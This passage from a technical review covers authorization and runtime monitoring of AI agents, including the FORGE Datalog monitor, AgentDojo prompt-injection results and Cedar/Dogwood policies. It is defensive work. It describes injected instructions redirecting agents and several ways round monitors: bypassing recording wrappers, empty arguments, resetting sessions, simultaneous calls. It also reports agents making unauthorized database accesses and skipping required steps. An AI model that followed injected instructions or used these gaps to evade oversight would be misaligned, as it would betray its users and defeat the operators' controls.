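Helper7 might read Dora's approval at 14:00, prepare the payment and send it at 14:10. Its token remains valid until 18:00 even if Dora withdraws her approval at 14:05. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this gap between seeing an approval and acting on it. It examines 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12, an approval did not cover the action the agent carried out, even though nothing had changed in between. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

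Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five language models would detect such changes when their instructions stated the authorization rule. Notifying the models in time prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notification, all five usually completed the task with an unauthorized action, even when they could have found the change by reading the current data. Telling an agent to respect approvals is therefore not enough if nothing prompts it to check them again.

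Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service must find a complete and current justification when it carries out an action. For a payment, this means an approval that is still in force, covers the exact invoice and amount, and rests on facts that are still true. The service either checks the justification and makes the payment in one indivisible step, or uses up a short-lived, single-use permission.

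A service must check the conditions for an action together, because different approvals may satisfy them separately. Suppose Dora approved an invoice for 3,200, and the supplier then raised it to 4,700. Carla approved the new amount but later withdrew her approval. If a service separately checks whether any approval is in force and whether any approval covers the current amount, both checks pass, because Dora's approval is still in force and Carla's was for 4,700. Yet neither approval justifies the payment. Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked proofs show that commit-time authorization avoids this error in the formal model, provided that issuers are honest and the policy requires approval of the current version.

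Even under the freshness requirements that DeTreville considered for Binder, an answer can become outdated before the payment goes through. Commit-time authorization prevents this by making the check part of the payment. In tests, protected services refused actions that had passed an earlier check but were no longer authorized. However, the service needs access to the current state of each approval, which removes much of the advantage of a token that it can verify offline.

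### Valid rights used for the wrong purpose

Suppose Dora approves `inv_88` and tells Helper7 to pay it once the goods arrive. The supplier sends an email falsely claiming that the goods have arrived, and Helper7 pays. The approval is current, the amount is below every limit and the signatures are valid, so Helper7 is authorized to pay the invoice. But the token cannot prove that Helper7 is doing what Dora wanted.

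*AIP* requires agents to state a purpose when they delegate, which helps an auditor, but a manipulated agent can write a plausible one. *SentinelAgent* (2026) adds to its tokens an intent vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a task description. Software can compare these vectors, but an agent can describe the right task and still carry out another. Syros and colleagues mention a framework by South and colleagues that translates a user's instructions into structured permissions for review. This can limit rights more closely to the task, as long as the user notices what is missing.

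In Dora's case, the token could require a third-party block in which the warehouse confirms the delivery. The false email would then not be enough, but someone has to think of that condition before Helper7 receives the token.

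## Datalog and Cedar rules on tool calls, 2025 to 2026

Helper7 paid an invoice because of a false delivery email, and its token contained no record that the email had influenced the payment. A monitor that records what an agent reads can take that influence into account. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe such a monitor, FORGE, which checks tool calls against Datalog rules. They first posted the work in February 2026 as a policy compiler, then revised and renamed it. Amazon offers a commercial service that checks tool calls against Cedar policies.

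### Facts about the run

FORGE wraps the functions through which an agent's software calls the model, runs tools and sends web requests. The wrappers record every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and hold each security-sensitive call until the monitor has decided on it. FORGE links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. For example, it links a model's reply to every message in the history the model received.

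The monitor bases each decision on three groups of facts:

- the action, including the tool and its arguments
- the identity and roles of the principal, which the policy engine verifies from a certificate, token or API key
- the events that may have influenced the action, and the links between them

Rules can derive `allow(A)` or `deny(A)` for an action `A`. The monitor refuses the action if it can derive `deny`. Otherwise it permits the action if it can derive `allow`, and if it can derive neither, it applies the operator's chosen default.

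FORGE is the closest descendant of the Datalog languages among these monitors, but it has no `says` construct. One operator writes the whole policy, and an approval is an event in the run rather than a signed statement that the policy can accept or reject.

Suppose Helper7 reads a supplier's email that contains a hidden instruction to send the company's price list to an outside address. It reads the price list and tries to send it. Palumbo and colleagues' rules for this kind of attack, with some predicates renamed, are:

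```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
secret(E)  :- sensitive(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).
deny(A) :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

FORGE supplies these facts:

```
untrusted(email).
sensitive(prices).
external_send(send_1).
depends_on(reply, email).
depends_on(reply, prices).
depends_on(send_1, reply).
```

| Step | Conclusion | Derived from |
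|---|---|---|
| 1 | `tainted(email)`, `secret(prices)` | the labels on the two documents |
| 2 | `tainted(reply)`, `secret(reply)` | the reply depends on both documents |
| 3 | `tainted(send_1)`, `secret(send_1)` | the tool call depends on the reply |
| 4 | `deny(send_1)` | step 3 and `external_send(send_1)` |

The rules for `tainted` and `secret` are recursive, so they still apply when the text passes through several agents before one of them tries to send it. Helper7 could still email the price list if it had read nothing untrusted, or answer the supplier if it had read nothing confidential.

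### Missing and extra dependencies

If FORGE failed to record `depends_on(reply, email)`, the monitor could not derive `tainted(reply)` or `deny(send_1)`. If the default were "allow", Helper7 could then send the price list. Under that default, a missing fact can make the monitor permit a call it would otherwise deny, even though the taint rule contains no "not".

A missing fact has the opposite effect on the approval rule that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for a drug research system. In simplified form, it is:

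```
allow(A) :- label_query(A), depends_on_same_agent(A, E),
            approval(E), role(fda_access).
```

An agent may query a drug database only if the query depends on an approval given to that same agent and the user has the right role. If the link to the approval is missing and the default is "deny", the agent cannot make a query it should be allowed to make.

Palumbo and colleagues describe extra links as conservative because they can lead to more blocking. That is true of the taint rule, but an extra link can make the approval rule too permissive:

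| Error in the record | Taint rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| A real dependency is missing | may permit a leak | may refuse an approved query |
| A false dependency is present | may refuse a harmless message | may accept an approval meant for something else |

FORGE's airline policy links confirmations to changes too broadly. It requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a reservation, but accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even one about a different reservation.

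Another of Palumbo and colleagues' rules denies a protected call if there is no approval. Although this rule contains "not", a missing approval only causes a refusal. A policy author therefore has to work out what happens if each fact is missing, and cannot judge a rule just by whether it contains negation.

The agent cannot withhold dependency facts, because FORGE's wrappers record them. The monitor also waits until its copy of the record includes everything known to have influenced the action. But FORGE's guarantee depends on the wrappers covering every relevant channel and recording events correctly. An agent's code could bypass them by opening a network connection directly. A wrapped function that starts several tasks at once could produce messages before FORGE has recorded them.

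The agent controls the arguments of its tool calls, so it can leave them out. One FORGE rule blocks a tainted message if its destination does not come from a trusted source. A call with an empty destination field would pass because there is no destination to check, so Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that blocks such calls.

### Negation in the earlier languages

Palumbo and colleagues cite Binder, SecPAL, Cassandra, DKAL and Soutei as authorization systems that build on Datalog with stratified negation. This is wrong for Binder, which has no negation, and misleading for SecPAL, which allows negation in queries but not in assertions. They also say that all five run in polynomial time for a fixed policy, but Cassandra does not guarantee this for every constraint domain.

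Becker's DynPAL, whose rules allow stratified negation, is a closer precedent for FORGE. FORGE collects most of its facts itself, so it can use negation more safely than a service that relies on the requester's credentials.

### Prompt injection tests

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while instructions hidden in tool outputs try to redirect them. The agent used GPT-4o. Each defense faced 97 tasks without an attack and 949 attacked runs, and Palumbo and colleagues repeated the whole set five times. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool outputs:

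| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, with taint on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, with checks on individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The policy in the third row, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks every consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. FORGE's own policy, in the last row, checks whether the user requested this kind of action and whether its target comes from the user or a trusted record. This lets an agent read an untrusted document and still send a message to the person the user named.

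This gets harder when the user describes a target indirectly, as in "delete the largest file". FORGE identifies the largest file from the file listing. But if the agent deletes that file and lists the folder again, the next file becomes the largest. An attacker could also arrange a search that returns only one file. Palumbo and colleagues closed both gaps with a rule that blocks the deletion if a different file is the largest in any listing the agent has seen.

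FORGE's policy stopped most of the attacks that got past the defense of repeating the request, but agents completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. Compared with the simpler defense of selecting tools in advance, FORGE reduced the rate of successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%, but task completion without an attack was about 11 percentage points lower. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, but not for one that only sorts email.

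The 0.9% figure (43 of 4,745 attacked runs) overstates the harm that got through. In 33 of those runs, AgentDojo counted an attempt as a success even though FORGE had blocked every harmful call. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE does not check. However, every attack used the same standard AgentDojo method, so the test does not show how FORGE would perform against an attacker who had studied its rules.

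### Business rules

τ²-Bench tests whether customer service agents can help simulated customers while following company rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on 50 airline tasks, four times each, with and without FORGE. The agents received the written rules in both cases, and FORGE also enforced a Datalog version of them. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%.

The gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of a task and a model in which FORGE refused something at least once. Success in these rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. A refusal included an explanation, so the agent could often correct its mistake and continue. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On 114 retail tasks, average success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

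Task success is also an imperfect measure of compliance, because τ²-Bench mainly checks the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the rules prohibit. Thirteen of those trials received full marks.

The drug research system, MALADE, uses five agents to assess whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. Without FORGE, its agents made 40 unauthorized accesses to the drug database in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. The average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE because the agents had to request approval and try again. This shows that FORGE can enforce a required step, but not that the step involved any judgment, because the refusal message told agents to keep requesting approval until they received it.

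With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds in the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's software. Most of the delay in a task comes from the extra model calls after a refusal.

FORGE can also enforce rules that need a judgment about text, but these are less reliable because a language model makes the judgment. If the model is wrong, Datalog applies the rule correctly but to a wrong fact. In a test with the personal assistant OpenClaw, one agent answered a manager's question about when Alex was free, and a FORGE rule called a language model to check whether the answer revealed why he was unavailable. The rule rejected a first draft that mentioned doctor's appointments, and the agent then gave only the times.

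### Cedar at the tool gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, can route tool calls through a gateway that checks them against Cedar policies. This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

AWS gives a refund as an example of how the gateway turns a tool call into a Cedar request. For Helper7's payment, the request would contain:

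| Part | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | the authenticated user | the identity token |
| Action | `pay_invoice` | the name of the tool |
| Resource | the gateway | the gateway's configuration |
| Context | invoice `inv_88`, amount 3,200 | the arguments of the tool call |

Whether a condition is safe depends on where its values come from. AWS points out that a model cannot alter the claims in the identity token, but the arguments come from the model. A limit of 5,000 on the amount works if the payment tool pays exactly the amount in the argument. Requiring an argument called `approved` to be true would be useless, because the model could set it to true. In the earlier Cedar policy, the approval came from the company's own records.

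When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway also leaves out any that the policies would always deny, so the model is less likely to try them.

Standard Cedar policies use only the current request. They cannot block a message on the grounds that Helper7 read a suspicious email earlier, require a previous approval or limit the total of several payments. But because they don't use events, a missing event cannot affect the result. Cedar's solver can also check them for every possible request, whereas Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that analysis of fully recursive policies is not always complete.

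### Adding history with Dogwood

AWS has partly filled this gap with Dogwood, an open-source language that adds conditions about past events to Cedar. InfoQ (2026) explains that the interpreter evaluates such a condition against the event history and puts the result in the request before Cedar decides. The following policy adapts an example from AWS's *Temporal policies* to the purchasing company:

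```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"RequestApproval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice: context.input.invoice,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The policy permits a payment if, during the past hour, the agent called a tool that requests approval and received a positive answer for the same invoice and amount. Unlike an `approved` argument, the answer comes from the tool. The policy still wouldn't detect that Dora had since withdrawn her approval.

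Dogwood can also count events or add up amounts, but a condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so the payment service still needs its own records to ensure that nobody pays an invoice twice.

The history covers only one session, and the application that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. This brings back the withholding problem. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives examples of a rule that forbids outside messages after an agent reads patient data and another that allows software deployment only after tests. If the agent could start a new session between the two steps, the first rule would allow the message and the second would block the deployment. AWS warns that limits on the number of actions also reset in a new session.

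The risk is smaller if AgentCore also hosts the agent, because the platform then carries the session's identifier in a signed token that the agent cannot change. An application that calls the gateway directly has to keep the identifier out of the agent's control.

Simultaneous calls can also exceed a limit. In an AWS example that InfoQ reports, three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has finished. A policy that adds up only completed transfers counts none of them when it checks each request, so all three can pass. The policy has to count requests instead.

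Dogwood checks which events came earlier in a session, while FORGE tracks which events may have influenced an action. The difference is small for a single agent whose model receives the full history each time, because FORGE then links each reply to everything before it. It matters more when several agents work separately. Under FORGE, one agent's suspicious email need not prevent another from sending a message if no information passed between them.

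### Policies drafted by language models

Companies usually write their rules in ordinary prose, and both systems can use a language model to translate these rules into policies. In AgentCore, software first generates a Cedar schema from the tool descriptions and checks that the model's draft refers only to real tools and parameters. Cedar's analyzer then looks for policies that permit everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In an AWS example, a refund policy requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier, so it never permits a refund. The system uses these findings to correct the draft. When an administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, the analyzer also checks how they interact.

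None of these checks compares the policy's meaning with the original text. If the model turned the limit of 5,000 into 50,000, the policy would still match the schema and contain no contradiction. AWS says the feedback significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures.

Palumbo and colleagues tried to check the meaning as well. Their procedure has four parts:

1. A model divides the text into numbered requirements, and every Datalog rule must refer to one of them. This reveals requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement.
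2. A model describes each rule in ordinary language without access to the original text. It then compares this description with the requirement.
3. The software checks the rules' assumptions about message roles and tool results against recorded runs, since a rule with a wrong assumption might never apply.
4. A model judges the tool calls in recorded runs according to the original text. The translation is finished when its decisions agree with the judge's, apart from cases found to be labeling errors.

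Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline rules five times and ran each version on three new tasks, five times per task. The handwritten policy and two of the translations each succeeded in all 15 runs. The other three translations succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures came from the same task. The airline's rules allow several grounds for cancellation, including travel insurance combined with an accepted reason such as illness. Some translations blocked a legitimate request because they required such a reason for every cancellation, or required the customer to confirm in their latest message.

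The comparison with the judge did not reveal this mistake because the recorded runs contained only three attempted cancellations, and all three broke the rules. A policy that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions. The translator and the judge also used the same model, so both could misinterpret a requirement in the same way. A company that relies on such checks needs test cases that the policy should permit as well as ones it should refuse.

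### The undecidability objection

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, object that static permissions cannot govern agents at all. Their proof concerns a verifier that examines an agent in advance and determines whether it could ever violate its permissions:

1. Assume that such a verifier exists and works for every agent.
2. Take any program and any input. Build an agent that ignores outside instructions, simulates the program on that input, and attempts a forbidden deletion only if the program halts.
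3. The verifier's answer about this agent would show whether the program halts.
4. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so the verifier cannot exist.

A monitor can work without the perfect prediction of agents' behavior that the proof rules out. The agent requests the deletion only if the simulated program halts, and the monitor then refuses the request. Datalog and Cedar can decide that request because they evaluate a fixed policy on a finite set of facts. Operating systems likewise enforce file permissions on programs whose behavior nobody can predict in general.

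Undecidability was a more serious problem for PolicyMaker than it is for FORGE and AgentCore, because PolicyMaker's policies could contain arbitrary programs. In FORGE and AgentCore, the agent is unpredictable, but the policy is written in a restricted language. Cedar's analyzer doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, because it examines which requests a policy would permit, whoever makes them.

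Shi and colleagues extend their argument to permissions that depend on the current context. A harmless action, such as listing files, may prepare a harmful one, and predicting this would require simulating everything the agent does next. But a monitor can permit the listing and refuse the later deletion. If two actions are harmful only in combination, a monitor that keeps a history of actions can refuse the second, as FORGE's taint rule does. This works only if someone has written a rule for the combination and the harm involves an action that the monitor checks.

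The objection is more convincing when an agent can use the same permission for different purposes. In Shi and colleagues' example, an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarize meeting notes or to look for password reset links. A rule that allows reading email allows both. FORGE could stop the agent from sending the links to an outsider, but not from including them in its final answer.

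Shi and colleagues propose dividing the trust in an agent's current information and intentions by the risk of the requested action. The system would permit the action if the result was high, ask the user if it was intermediate, and refuse if it was low. This method also decides one action at a time, so the proof is no reason to prefer it to a Datalog policy. It needs a reliable estimate of how far to trust the agent at that moment.

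*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical difficulty. A tool call that deletes a particular file looks the same whether the user requested the cleanup or an attacker's instruction caused it. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor needs to know which instruction the model followed. The paper defines an idealized function that would supply this information, but does not claim that anyone can build a perfect one.

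FORGE records which messages could have influenced an action, but it cannot identify which one the model followed. If a user's request and an attacker's instruction both precede a tool call, the record links the call to both. The policy then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the user named the recipient, and will sometimes block legitimate work. This probably explains part of the fall in completed tasks on AgentDojo.
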